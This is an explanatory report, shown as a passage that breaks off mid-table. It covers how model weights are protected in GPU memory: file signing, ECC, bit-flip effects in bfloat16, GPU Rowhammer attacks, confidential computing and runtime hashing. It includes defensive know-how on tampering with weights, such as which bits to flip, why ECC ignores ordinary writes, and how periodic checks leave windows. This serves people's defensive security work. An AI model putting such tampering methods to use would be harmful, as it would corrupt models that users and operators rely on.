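# Checking that AI model weights have not been altered in GPU and server memory

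## How weights are held in memory and how they can change there

A trained AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Developers distribute the weights as ordinary files. To run the model, a server reads these files and copies the weights into the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. It then computes every answer from that copy, so anyone who changes the copy changes the model without changing the files on disk.

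Publicly known ways to prevent or detect such a change come from several fields. Some memory hardware corrects its own errors using error-correcting code (ECC). Some processors isolate a workload from the rest of the machine and can sign a report of what they started with. Operators can also compute fingerprints of the weights and compare them later. Looking at the weights directly is little use. Google (2025) called a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" when explaining why publishers should sign them. Judging any of these protections requires knowing where the weights sit, what form they take there, and who or what could alter them.

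### From a signed file to GPU memory

A model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB of files, which the publisher may have signed using a cryptographic hash and a digital signature. The hash turns data of any length into a short fingerprint (256 bits for the common SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but cannot forge one.

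*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry format in which the publisher lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole list. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they change the list too, the signature no longer matches. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue this way since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* page offers signatures for the Granite models and labels the feature experimental. Both companies leave it to the downloader to run the verification command, so a signed model may be used without being checked.

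This kind of verification happens at load time and covers the weights on their way from storage into memory. *BadEngram* (2026), which is mainly about planting backdoors in models with a built-in lookup memory, includes a strict version. Its verifier confirms the signature on the list, recomputes every hash, and rejects missing, extra or modified files before loading starts. It passed a clean production model and rejected the same model after the attack had altered six blocks of weights. A check of the lookup table alone would have missed the attack, because a hash covers only the bytes it is computed from and the table had not changed.

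*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) analyzes the start-up of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving models. By default, vLLM maps the weight files into server memory and copies them from there to the GPU, while some alternative loaders bypass server memory. The copying takes just under five seconds for a model with 16 billion weights. In most of the paper's runs, vLLM did not read from the disk at all, because the operating system still had the files cached in server memory. A model that restarts often may therefore load from this cached copy, which can also be altered.

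The bytes also change for legitimate reasons on their way to GPU memory. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) list what happens to a block of weights when it reaches a vLLM worker. The software fuses the block with related blocks, rearranges it and selects the part this worker needs. It slices that part across GPUs, so that with eight GPUs each might hold an eighth of every matrix, and copies it into a buffer. It may then quantize the numbers (store them at lower precision) and pad them to suit the hardware before writing the result to its final place in GPU memory.

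The publisher's hash is computed from the files, and in general nobody can compare it directly with what the GPU holds. To check GPU memory, the operator has to compute a new reference value after the conversion, at a moment when the operator has some reason to trust the result.

Once in place, the weights stay until the process ends or somebody replaces them. On a steadily used server that can be days. Engineers are also working to make reloads rarer:

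- *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving weights in GPU memory even after the platform has released the model instance that used them.
- *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes one system that loads models into server memory before any request arrives, and another that loads them onto idle GPUs.
- The serving engine SGLang can release weights and bring them back while the server process stays alive, without going back to disk.

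All of this saves time, but it also means that a check done when the files are read runs less often for each hour the weights are in use.

Integrity checks normally cover only the files. *BadEngram* lists "runtime modification after verification" among the things its verifier does not detect, along with files that were already malicious when the publisher signed them. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write that the server's main processor usually computes a hash before the model is transferred to the GPU, and that monitoring after that is "typically absent or limited". This is the judgement of two Intel researchers, not a survey of operators, but it is consistent with the signing tools above, which all work on files.

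Spoczynski and Melara also point out that somebody could alter the data during loading, after the check and before the GPU uses it. They propose doing the hashing on the GPU, next to the running model. The sample loader in their paper doesn't do this. It hashes the file's contents, then opens the file again and loads that second reading into server memory, so the data could still be altered between the check and its use.

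### How memory stores a weight

GPU memory comes in two main kinds. Most data-centre accelerators use HBM, which stacks memory chips vertically, while workstation and consumer cards use GDDR, which lays them flat around the processor. Both store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the hardware has to refresh that charge every few tens of milliseconds. A bit flip is a stored 0 becoming 1 or the reverse.

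How much a flip matters depends on which bit it hits. A common format for weights is bfloat16, which Google devised for neural networks. It uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent E that sets the number's scale, and seven for a fraction F that fills in the detail. Leaving aside a few special cases, the value is

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{E-127} \times (1 + F/128)$$

The number 0.5 has E = 126 and F = 0. Here is what a single flip does to it:

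| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| last fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.504 |
| first fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| sign | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| second exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The bit flip in the last row is the most dangerous. A network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so one weight of 10³⁸ overwhelms everything else in the sum. Nearly every weight in a model is vulnerable to this flip, because trained weights are mostly well below 2 in magnitude, and every bfloat16 number below 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit. Changing that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous. In FP16, another 16-bit format with only five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is smaller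 but still far larger than a normal weight.

*What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (2020) quotes Google as saying that it gave the exponent so many bits because networks are much more sensitive to the exponent's size than to the fraction. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, found a similar difference when they flipped bits in the FP16 weights of image-recognition models on a GPU. Flipping the top exponent bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%, while flips in the fraction changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts for each model and type of flip, so a random flip would often do less damage.

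A scan for absurd values can miss deliberate changes, because someone who can write freely to the memory can replace whole matrices with numbers of ordinary size.

### Five causes of change

The protections differ mostly in which causes they address, so it helps to keep five apart.

1. A hardware accident can flip a bit with nobody intending it, for instance when radiation strikes a memory cell. *The impact of Faults on DNNs* (2021) studied such single flips in LeNet5, a very small network, and found that the damage depends on the position of the bit. If no part of the system reports the error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

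2. Another customer on the same GPU can disturb a neighbour's memory. Some cloud set-ups let customers take turns on one GPU, and their data may then share a memory bank. Lin and colleagues assumed this setting, with ECC switched off. Their program had only an ordinary user's privileges and no permission to write to the victim's data; it used Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory. An operator who gives each customer a whole GPU takes away the shared bank that this attack needs.

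3. Compromised privileged host software or firmware can write to memory directly. This group includes the operating system, the hypervisor (which divides a machine among virtual machines), the drivers and the firmware. An intruder at this level has no need of memory faults, and may also control the program that is supposed to do the checking. Spoczynski and Melara treat the hypervisor and the host operating system as untrusted for this reason.

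4. Someone with physical access can attach hardware to the machine. Spoczynski and Melara list malicious devices that reach GPU memory without going through the main processor, and tampering on the connection between processor and GPU.

5. An insider or a malicious library can use the normal means of writing weights. Code that runs inside the serving process can usually change the weights as it would any other data, and a modern serving stack pulls in a great many outside libraries.

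The fifth cause, an overwrite by the serving engine itself, is easy to underrate because nothing breaks. Serving engines have legitimate reasons to overwrite weights while a server is running. In reinforcement learning, for example, a trainer repeatedly updates a model and sends each new version to the servers that generate its practice answers. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation describes a standard procedure for this. Such transfers can be fast. Hao and colleagues sent a full set of weights for Kimi K2, which takes up about 2 TB, from 32 training machines to 16 serving machines in 7.53 seconds.

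vLLM does restrict the feature, and its web interface for weight transfer works only if the operator has turned on a developer mode. The engine also keeps a version label for the weights. But committing a new label after an update is optional, and an operator can change the label without changing any weights, so the label is bookkeeping and not evidence of what the memory holds.

### Checking weights that are already in memory

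A runtime check reads the weights in GPU memory while the model is serving and compares them with a reference value. The kind of reference value needed depends on which cause of alteration the check is meant to guard against.

A checksum may be enough to detect hardware accidents. It is a short number that is quick to compute, such as the last 32 bits of the sum of all the weights, with each weight's 16 bits read as a whole number. Flipping any single bit changes the checksum, but a person altering weights on purpose can make a second alteration that restores its original value.

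A cryptographic hash rules that out, since finding a compensating change is infeasible. But an intruder who can overwrite both the weights and the stored hash can make the two match again. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the computation, so that someone without the key cannot produce the right value for altered weights. The operator then has to keep the key somewhere the intruder cannot reach, which is hard on a machine whose operating system the intruder controls. None of these methods helps if the intruder can make the checking program always report success.

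The size of the weights is a separate difficulty, which a Merkle tree helps with. The operator splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until a single root hash covers all the weights. Splitting 16 GB into 1 MB blocks gives about 16,000 blocks. To check one block against the root, a program hashes that block and then computes about 14 small hashes up the tree, instead of reading all 16 GB again. Spoczynski and Melara use such trees so that each GPU can hash its own share of a large model, and so that updating one part doesn't require rehashing the rest.

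Their command-line examples include a monitor that repeats its check every 30 seconds. Even with perfect hashing, altered weights could produce answers for up to 30 seconds before being detected, and an intruder who restored the originals before the next check would leave no mismatch to find.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Weights have integrity if nobody has changed them, and confidentiality if nobody unauthorised has read them. Either can fail without the other. Copying a model changes none of its bits, so checking a hash will not detect the theft. If the hardware encrypts memory but stores no check value alongside, someone with physical access cannot read the weights but can still overwrite the encrypted bytes, which the processor will decrypt into different numbers without raising an error.

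The distinction between confidentiality and integrity matters when reading product claims, because vendors sell much of the relevant hardware on the promise that the cloud provider cannot see the customer's data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's other software, including its operator's, and confidential computing means running a workload inside one. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what firmware, software and settings it started with. Both can also support integrity, to a degree that depends on the design, but a promise that nobody can read the weights does not establish that nobody can change them. Keeping the weights of an openly published model confidential has no value, since anyone can download them, but people relying on the model's answers still need the copy in memory to be the one the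 publisher released.

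## What error-correcting memory is designed to catch

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with every block of data. The hardware computes these check bits when it stores the block and tests whether they still match the data when it reads the block back. If a bit has flipped in between, the mismatch can show which one, and the hardware flips it back before the processor uses it, without any action by the serving software.

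### Repairing one flip and reporting two

Error correction relies on the Hamming distance between two strings of bits, which is the number of positions where they differ. For example, the distance between 1011 and 0010 is 2. A code treats only some strings as valid, and its designer picks them so that any two valid strings are at least some minimum distance apart.

Suppose the minimum distance is 4, meaning any two valid strings differ in at least 4 bits. After one flip, a string differs from the original by 1 bit and from every other valid string by at least 3, so the hardware can correct the error by restoring the nearest valid string. After two flips, it may differ by 2 bits from several valid strings, so the hardware can detect the error but can't determine which string was the original. After three flips, it may differ by only 1 bit from a wrong valid string, and the hardware will then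 mistakenly change it to that string. Engineers call such a code SECDED, for single error correction, double error detection.

A small version stores four data bits in eight. Take the data 1011. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, chosen so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5, 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6, 7
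- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6, 7

The eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. On a read, the hardware adds up the numbers of the groups that contain an odd number of 1s. Position 6 belongs only to groups 2 and 4, so a flip there gives 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the flipped bit. The same method works for the other six positions.

| Positions flipped | Stored bits | Sum of odd groups | Total number of 1s | Response of the hardware | Data returned |
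|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0110011 0 | 0 | even | no error | 1011 |
| 6 | 0110001 0 | 6 | odd | flips bit 6 back | 1011 |
| 6 and 3 | 0100001 0 | 5 | even | reports an uncorrectable error | none |
| 6, 3 and 2 | 0000001 0 | 7 | odd | flips bit 7 | 0000 |

In the last row, the hardware cannot distinguish three flips from one flip at position 7. It therefore changes a correct bit, returns 0000 instead of 1011, and records one successful repair.

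For larger blocks, r group checks can produce 2^r different sums. Each of the k data bits and r check bits needs its own sum, and "no error" needs one too:

$$2^r \geq k + r + 1$$

For 64 data bits, this gives r = 7, and the overall parity bit brings the number of check bits to 8. This is the classic layout for server memory. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes it for standard DDR4 modules, which transfer 64 data bits and 8 check bits together.

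Three flips in one of these 72-bit blocks always make the total odd. The seven group checks then have 128 possible outcomes, 72 of which match a single flip somewhere in the block. If the outcomes are about equally likely, the hardware will miscorrect about 56% of triple flips, close to the roughly 55% that Kim and colleagues quote from earlier work on one memory design.

### What is public about ECC in GPUs

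GPU memory has less room for check bits than server memory, because GPUs fetch data in blocks of only 32 bytes. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that current GPU memories provide 2 bytes of check bits per block, half the proportion in DDR4. HBM also has on-die ECC, a second code that works inside the memory chips, and HBM4 adds a third code for the link between memory and processor.

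| Memory | Data block | Check bits used by the memory controller | Other check bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 server modules | 64 bits | 8 | none |
| GDDR6 workstation cards, by outside analysis | 256 bits | 16 | not known |
| HBM4 | 256 bits | 16 | 32 on the die, 8 for the link |

The on-die code in HBM4 can repair up to 16 wrong bits if they lie in one aligned group, which suits faults in circuits that serve several neighbouring cells. It cannot repair faults outside the memory array, such as those in the vertical connections between stacked chips. Ko and colleagues also note that in HBM3 one failing driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once, twice what the on-die code can repair.

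Designers can use the controller's 16 bits for a SECDED code or for a code that only detects errors. A SECDED code over 256 data bits needs only 10 bits, and the other six improve detection. Even so, about 0.4% of large errors go undetected, according to Kim and colleagues, compared with about 0.002% for a detection-only code. They write that most HBM4 systems use one of these two approaches.

NVIDIA does not say which code its GPUs use. Its *Overview* of memory error handling lists "ECC correction of single bit errors" and a 10% improvement in coverage of uncorrectable errors, without explaining either. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that GDDR6 workstation cards apply SECDED to 128 bits of data at a time, with eight check bits. By the formula above, full SECDED needs nine check bits for 128 data bits, so the real code probably works differently. Any estimate of how often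 three or more flips would go unnoticed depends on what that code is.

Whether ECC is switched on depends on the product. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, says that Hopper and Blackwell cards, the two data-centre generations after Ampere, have on-die ECC enabled by default and that users can turn it off. The Ukrainian news site Mezha reports that on-die ECC in HBM3 and GDDR7 is permanently enabled. Hellstrom probably meant the memory controller's error-correcting code, which NVIDIA calls system-level ECC and which users can turn on or off on many cards.

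NVIDIA advises owners of workstation and data-centre cards from the Volta generation onward to make sure error-correcting code (ECC) memory is on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Customers don't always control this setting. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues note that ECC somewhat reduces speed and capacity on GDDR cards, and that Amazon's and Google's clouds let a guest virtual machine disable it. The *GPUThor* team rented three other models of workstation card from a cloud provider that offered no way to enable ECC. Among consumer cards, the RTX 3090 Ti and 4090 had a switch for ECC, but NVIDIA removed it from the driver for the 5090, according to Notebookcheck's *You can no longer toggle ECC states on the RTX 5090 Blackwell*.

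When a data-centre GPU such as the A100 or H100 finds a memory error it can't repair, it contains the error by stopping the affected program while others continue. The driver marks the page of memory as unusable, and at the next reset the hardware permanently replaces the bad row with a spare. NVIDIA (2022) describes these steps in an application note and adds that in rare cases containment fails and the error may affect everything running on the GPU. After uncorrectable errors, the GPU can replace up to eight rows in each bank of memory and 512 in total. An attempt to replace a row beyond either limit marks the card as a candidate for return. Workstation cards of the Ampere generation have spare rows but no containment, so an uncorrectable error stops all work on the card until somebody resets it.

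Memory repairs can cause a false alarm about tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty HBM3 channels, which changes the measurements that the GPU reports in attestation. NVIDIA warns that older drivers treat this change as a mismatch.

Some memory systems also run a background task, called scrubbing, that reads through memory and repairs single bit flips before a second one occurs in the same block. NVIDIA's application note doesn't mention scrubbing and excludes correctable errors from its scope. Serving a model has part of the same effect, because a dense model reads almost all its weights for every token it produces, so the hardware checks them many times a second. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so rarely used weights could go unread for much longer.

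Operators can track memory errors with NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi, which counts corrected and uncorrected errors separately for the GPU's main memory and the small memories on the processor itself. A practitioner's blog (vineethac, 2025) recommends watching for a rising count of corrected errors and taking a GPU out of service after any uncorrected one. nvidia-smi also reports how many memory rows the GPU has replaced, and Meta's open-source cluster monitor includes a *row_remap* check for replacements that are pending or have failed.

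A rising number of corrected errors could come from an ageing chip or from somebody trying to flip bits, and a count of zero doesn't show that the weights are the ones the operator loaded.

### Why ECC does not notice an ordinary write

The memory controller computes check bits whenever it writes data and uses them to look for errors whenever it reads the data back. The check bits therefore always correspond to whatever the controller last wrote. ECC does not record what the block contained before or who is allowed to change it.

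In the small example, if a program writes 0000 over 1011, the controller computes new check bits and stores 00000000, which is a valid string. The next read finds an even number of 1s in every group and returns 0000 with no error. Even if the program replaces every weight in the model this way, the error counters do not increase.

The memory controller computes the right check bits for anyone who can write to memory, so keeping the code secret would not expose their changes. Neither would adding a secret key, if the controller applied it to every write. Secrecy would matter only against someone who changes the stored bits without going through the controller. That person could work out matching check bits for an ordinary code because it contains no secret.

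What ECC covers, then, depends on how a change reaches the memory:

| Cause of change | How it reaches the memory | What ECC does |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware accident | a cell changes without a write | repairs one flip per block, reports two, may miss more |
| Another customer using Rowhammer | a cell changes without a write | the same, while flips per block stay few |
| Compromised host software or firmware | ordinary writes | nothing |
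| Physical access | usually writes through the controller, or changes data on its way there | nothing in those cases |
| Insider or malicious library | ordinary writes | nothing |

Even the Rowhammer row needs a caveat, because the attack in *GPUThor* bypassed ECC on a workstation card. Host software with enough privileges may be able to turn off system-level ECC, which would remove the protection in the first two rows as well.

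### Check bits stored inside the weights

Another line of research protects some bits more than others. *RangeGuard* would use the existing 16 check bits to protect the rough size of each number. If a flip moves a weight into a different range, the memory controller replaces the weight with a typical value from the correct range. It ignores flips that stay within the range. In simulations, this kept a small Llama model working with one bit in a million flipped, while a single flip in a critical position badly damaged the unprotected model. The scheme would need new memory controllers. A repaired weight is also only close to the original, so a cryptographic hash of the weights would no longer match.

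Other schemes hide the check bits in the weights themselves and need no extra memory. In Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, the target is models with 8-bit weights, and the preparation happens once, before deployment:

1. Find the layers where flips do the most damage.
2. Compute check bits for the top three to five bits of each weight in those layers.
3. Write the check bits into the lowest bits of weights in sturdier layers, where small changes barely affect accuracy.
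4. Use a secret key to scramble both the check bits and the assignment of weights to blocks, so that an attacker can't easily pile flips into one block.

For language models, each block covers the top four bits of 12 weights. The code adds 88 check bits to these 48 data bits and can repair up to 12 flipped bits per block. Each weight has only one sign bit, so an attack that flips only sign bits can flip at most 12 bits in a block and always fails against protected layers.

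The tests used error rates far higher than a healthy data-centre GPU would see. Such rates suit small devices that run at reduced voltage to save energy. With 12% of bits flipped in the protected layers, the image model ResNet-18 still scored 93.1% on a standard test, against 95.1% with no flips and about 10% with no protection. Rahaman and colleagues say that accuracy stays within about one percentage point up to that rate, but in their own tests one vision transformer fell from 85.6% to 77.9%. The language model tests flipped at most 8% of bits. At 6%, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 77.9% to 51.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in a run where some check bits had to go into the protected layers.

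The SANAI paper compares its method with five earlier versions of the idea under clustered errors, with 6% of bits flipped. Weight nulling and opportunistic parity kept almost none of their original accuracy, while value-aware parity kept 58% and E3-CODE kept 72%. E3-CODE-H, the strongest of the five, kept 94%, and SANAI kept 97%. The SANAI and E3-CODE teams overlap, and the earlier methods' figures come from the E3-CODE paper, which used different reference models, so the three-point gap is weak evidence that SANAI is better.

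SANAI has several limits that matter for tampering. The main results assume that no errors hit the layers carrying the check bits; when errors hit those too, ResNet-18 fell to 89.3%. At most about 48% of a model can be protected without the check bits spilling into the protected layers, and 4-bit models don't have enough spare room for the scheme. The protected weights also have to include the layer being attacked. Ten chosen bit flips cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 27% on MMLU, and protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference because the attacked layer was not among them. Protecting 30% restored the model exactly.

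Unlike ordinary ECC, SANAI does not recompute its check bits when software writes to memory, so an overwrite of protected weights should show up as errors at the next decoding. The paper tested bit flips but not overwrites, and an intruder could still change unprotected weights, or the decoder if it runs as software on the same machine. The paper does not claim "a cryptographic guarantee" for the key. An operator would also need a new reference hash, because writing check bits into the weights changes the file that the publisher signed.

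## What confidential computing and attestation are designed to guarantee

Confidential computing restricts who can write to memory, and attestation lets outsiders confirm that the restriction was in place when the server started. Error-correcting memory has no such restriction and accepts any write that arrives through the memory controller. Most of the public material is about NVIDIA, whose Hopper GPUs were the first commercial GPUs with a confidential mode.

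### How a confidential GPU server starts

Confidential computing begins on the main processor, because NVIDIA's GPUs cannot provide it alone. The server creates a confidential virtual machine (VM) using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that each confidential VM has its own temporary key. An engine in the memory controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. The hypervisor can still stop the VM, but it does not have the key.

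Encryption alone would not prevent the host from overwriting the VM's memory with garbage. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore recommends AMD processors with SEV-SNP, a version of SEV that adds protection against attacks on memory integrity. As the VM starts, the processor also records a measurement (a hash) of the VM's initial software and settings.

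An operator switches on the GPU's confidential mode with a setting stored on the card, which takes effect at the next reset. A security processor then checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's firmware before letting it run, and the hardware blocks changes to the firmware until another reset. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory. A firewall stops the main processor from reading or writing that region and from reaching most of the GPU's control registers. NVIDIA also disables the debugging port and limits the server's remote management chip to basic information about the card's health.

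The host can no longer write to protected GPU memory, but the weights still have to pass through the host to get there. The driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The VM encrypts each block of data and puts it in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that the host can read and alter. The GPU fetches the block, checks it, and decrypts it into protected memory.

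The check relies on AES-GCM, an encryption method that produces a tag along with the encrypted data. For the nth message,

$$(C_n, T_n) = \text{GCM}_K(n, P_n)$$

where P is the original data, K the secret key, C the encrypted data and T the tag. Suppose the host flips one bit of C₉ in the bounce buffer. The GPU computes the tag again from what it received, gets something other than T₉, and reports an error. If the host instead puts back message 5, which is genuine but old, the GPU still uses its own count of n = 9, and the tag fails again. This closes off one of the threats from physical access too, since a device on the connection between processor and GPU would have to forge a tag without the key.

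The GPU's attestation report contains measurements of its firmware and selected security settings. The GPU signs these using a chain of trust based on a private key that NVIDIA burns into every GPU at manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. The report does not include a hash of everything in GPU memory. That would be a lot of data to measure, and NVIDIA could not publish a reference value for it because every customer loads something different.

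A verifier, running inside the VM or remotely, compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver release. NVIDIA's own remote attestation service can also check the main processor's evidence. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver blocks work until either the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit. GPU programs can therefore run without a successful check, although Nertney and Mandakolathur describe them as running only after it succeeds. A customer who wants assurance about someone else's server needs to see the attestation evidence, because a working GPU does not show that the check succeeded.

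The last step is to release the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the exchange:

1. A program inside the VM asks an outside key broker for the key and sends it evidence from the CPU and the GPU.
2. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with a list of approved measurements. The service may ask NVIDIA or Intel to validate the evidence about their hardware.
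3. If everything matches, the broker returns a token, which the program exchanges for the key.
4. The VM decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

Key release is mainly meant to keep weights secret, and it protects integrity only indirectly. It prevents unapproved software from decrypting the real weights, but an operator could still serve a different model that needs no key. Successful decryption also doesn't always show that the file is unaltered. To detect changes, either the model's publisher must have used an encryption method with an authentication tag, such as AES-GCM, or the approved software must also check a signature or hash.

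### GPU memory in Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted once they reach GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Intel's and NVIDIA's technology keeps weights "encrypted and integrity-protected" throughout, including in GPU memory. Verma and Drean (2026) write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not encrypted on either Hopper or Blackwell. Both teams ran Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode to measure speed, and neither tried to inspect the memory.

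There is little doubt that Hopper GPUs leave data in HBM unencrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that code and data must be in plain form in GPU memory for the GPU to work on them, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists unprotected HBM among the H100's weaknesses. NVIDIA relies instead on packaging, with the HBM chips sealed in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues think opening the package to probe them would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

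For Blackwell, the best evidence is in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, which describe confidential mode on the B200, a data-centre GPU with HBM, and on the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which uses GDDR7. The descriptions are nearly identical, but only the one for the RTX PRO 6000 says that traffic between the GPU and its external memory is encrypted. That difference makes sense physically, because GDDR chips sit on the circuit board, where someone could probe the wiring. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs but no encryption of HBM.

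The evidence on the other side is weak. Asad and Grunseid include bulk copies, commands, and traffic between GPUs in their list of boundaries that confidential mode encrypts, but not GPU memory. They also state that they did not audit any security property. *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes HBM encryption to the B100, a close relative of the B200, but no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time, so the paper includes no test of it. The B200 most likely leaves its HBM unencrypted and blocks outside access to it. This reading rests partly on an omission, since NVIDIA does not state outright in either document that the B200's memory is unencrypted.

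Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, treats a whole rack as one trusted environment. NVIDIA lists encryption for Rubin's connections to other devices, between CPUs and GPUs, and between GPUs, but not for the GPU's HBM4 memory.

| GPU | Memory encrypted | Cryptographic integrity check on stored data | Memory closed to the host | Links between GPUs encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100, H200 (HBM) | no | none documented | yes | no |
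| Blackwell B200, B300 (HBM) | most likely not | none documented | yes | yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition (GDDR7) | yes | none documented | yes | one GPU per VM in the 2025 release |
| Rubin (HBM4) | not documented | none documented | yes, by the rack-level design | yes |

NVIDIA's marketing article on zero-trust architecture calls workloads on Hopper and Blackwell "memory-encrypted". The VM's CPU memory is encrypted, but on most of these GPUs, the memory that holds the weights during serving apparently is not.

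The missing encryption matters little against tampering by host software, because a working firewall that rejects the write is enough. Encryption would matter more against someone with physical access to the memory chips, and only if combined with an integrity check.

### Reports of the start, not of the weights

NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". After the VM boots, the hardware signs the measurements, and the server then takes minutes to load the model weights. The report does not cover those weights, so two servers with identical reports could hold different models.

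*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), an earlier design, did examine a GPU while it was running. It was designed to attest NVIDIA's A100, which came before Hopper and has no full confidential mode. The verifier runs on the same machine in an SGX enclave, an older kind of trusted area on Intel processors. It sends the GPU a random challenge, which a program on the GPU uses to compute a checksum over its own code. To pass, the GPU must return the correct checksum quickly.

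The speed requirement makes cheating hard. The program occupies all of the GPU's processing units and as many registers (the fastest storage on the chip) as it can. If an attacker adds instructions to fake the checksum, those instructions also need registers, so some values move to slower memory. Each access there takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4, and the verifier detects the delay. If the answer passes, the verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key, and the GPU then accepts only commands and data authenticated with that key.

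SAGE's self-check covers its own code, not a model's weights. It also assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed and the attacker has no physical access. Its advantage was that it needed no secret built into the GPU. Ivanov and colleagues saw it as a stopgap for GPUs without hardware support and a second layer of protection for GPUs with it.

### Modelwrap: attesting the check

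Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, published a way to tie the weights to the start-up report. Its system, Modelwrap, includes the weights' hash and the software that enforces it in the report, but not the weights themselves. If the report shows that the VM started with a particular hash and will refuse any data that doesn't match it, the report limits what the VM can load later.

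Modelwrap prepares each model once. It downloads an exact version of the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It then builds a Merkle tree over the image in 4 KB blocks. Anyone can repeat these steps for a public model and should get the same 32-byte root hash.

Tinfoil puts the root hash on the kernel command line, a string of settings that the VM's operating system receives as it boots. The processor includes this string in its launch measurement, so a different root hash would produce a different attestation report. When the unmodified serving engine reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes each block and follows the tree up to the root. If the hashes do not match, the kernel returns a read error instead of the block.

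The tree is wide, which keeps it small. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so one 4 KB block has room for 128 of them, and the hashes take up

$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \frac{1}{128^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%$$

of the size of the model, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, and four levels of hashes are enough to connect any of them to the root. For Kimi K2, at 554 GB, building the image took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Checking every block also makes loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but it does not slow the model once it is running.

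Modelwrap also closes the gap between checking a file and loading it, because the kernel checks the same bytes it hands to the engine. An operator could get a similar guarantee by building the weights into the VM image, but would then need a separate image for every model. Android phones have used the underlying technique since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

The guarantee is narrower for a private model. Customers can confirm that the root hash is the same as last week, and therefore that the server loads the same weights, but they can't compute the hash themselves or tell whether the original weights were sound. The design also depends on customers checking the attestation report.

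### After the weights reach GPU memory

Tinfoil writes that once the model is in GPU memory, "dm-verity is out of the path". The kernel checks data only when reading it from the disk, so files that a restart loads from the VM's memory cache may also go unchecked, although the host cannot write to that cache.

Modelwrap guarantees that the measured software converts the weights on their way to the GPU, but it doesn't check the result. If a bug in that software corrupts the weights, the root hash will still match.

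From then on, protection depends on who can write to the memory. Against the five causes of change, a confidential GPU server is designed to do the following:

| Cause of change | Protection from confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Hardware accident | none for data in GPU memory, so ECC is still necessary |
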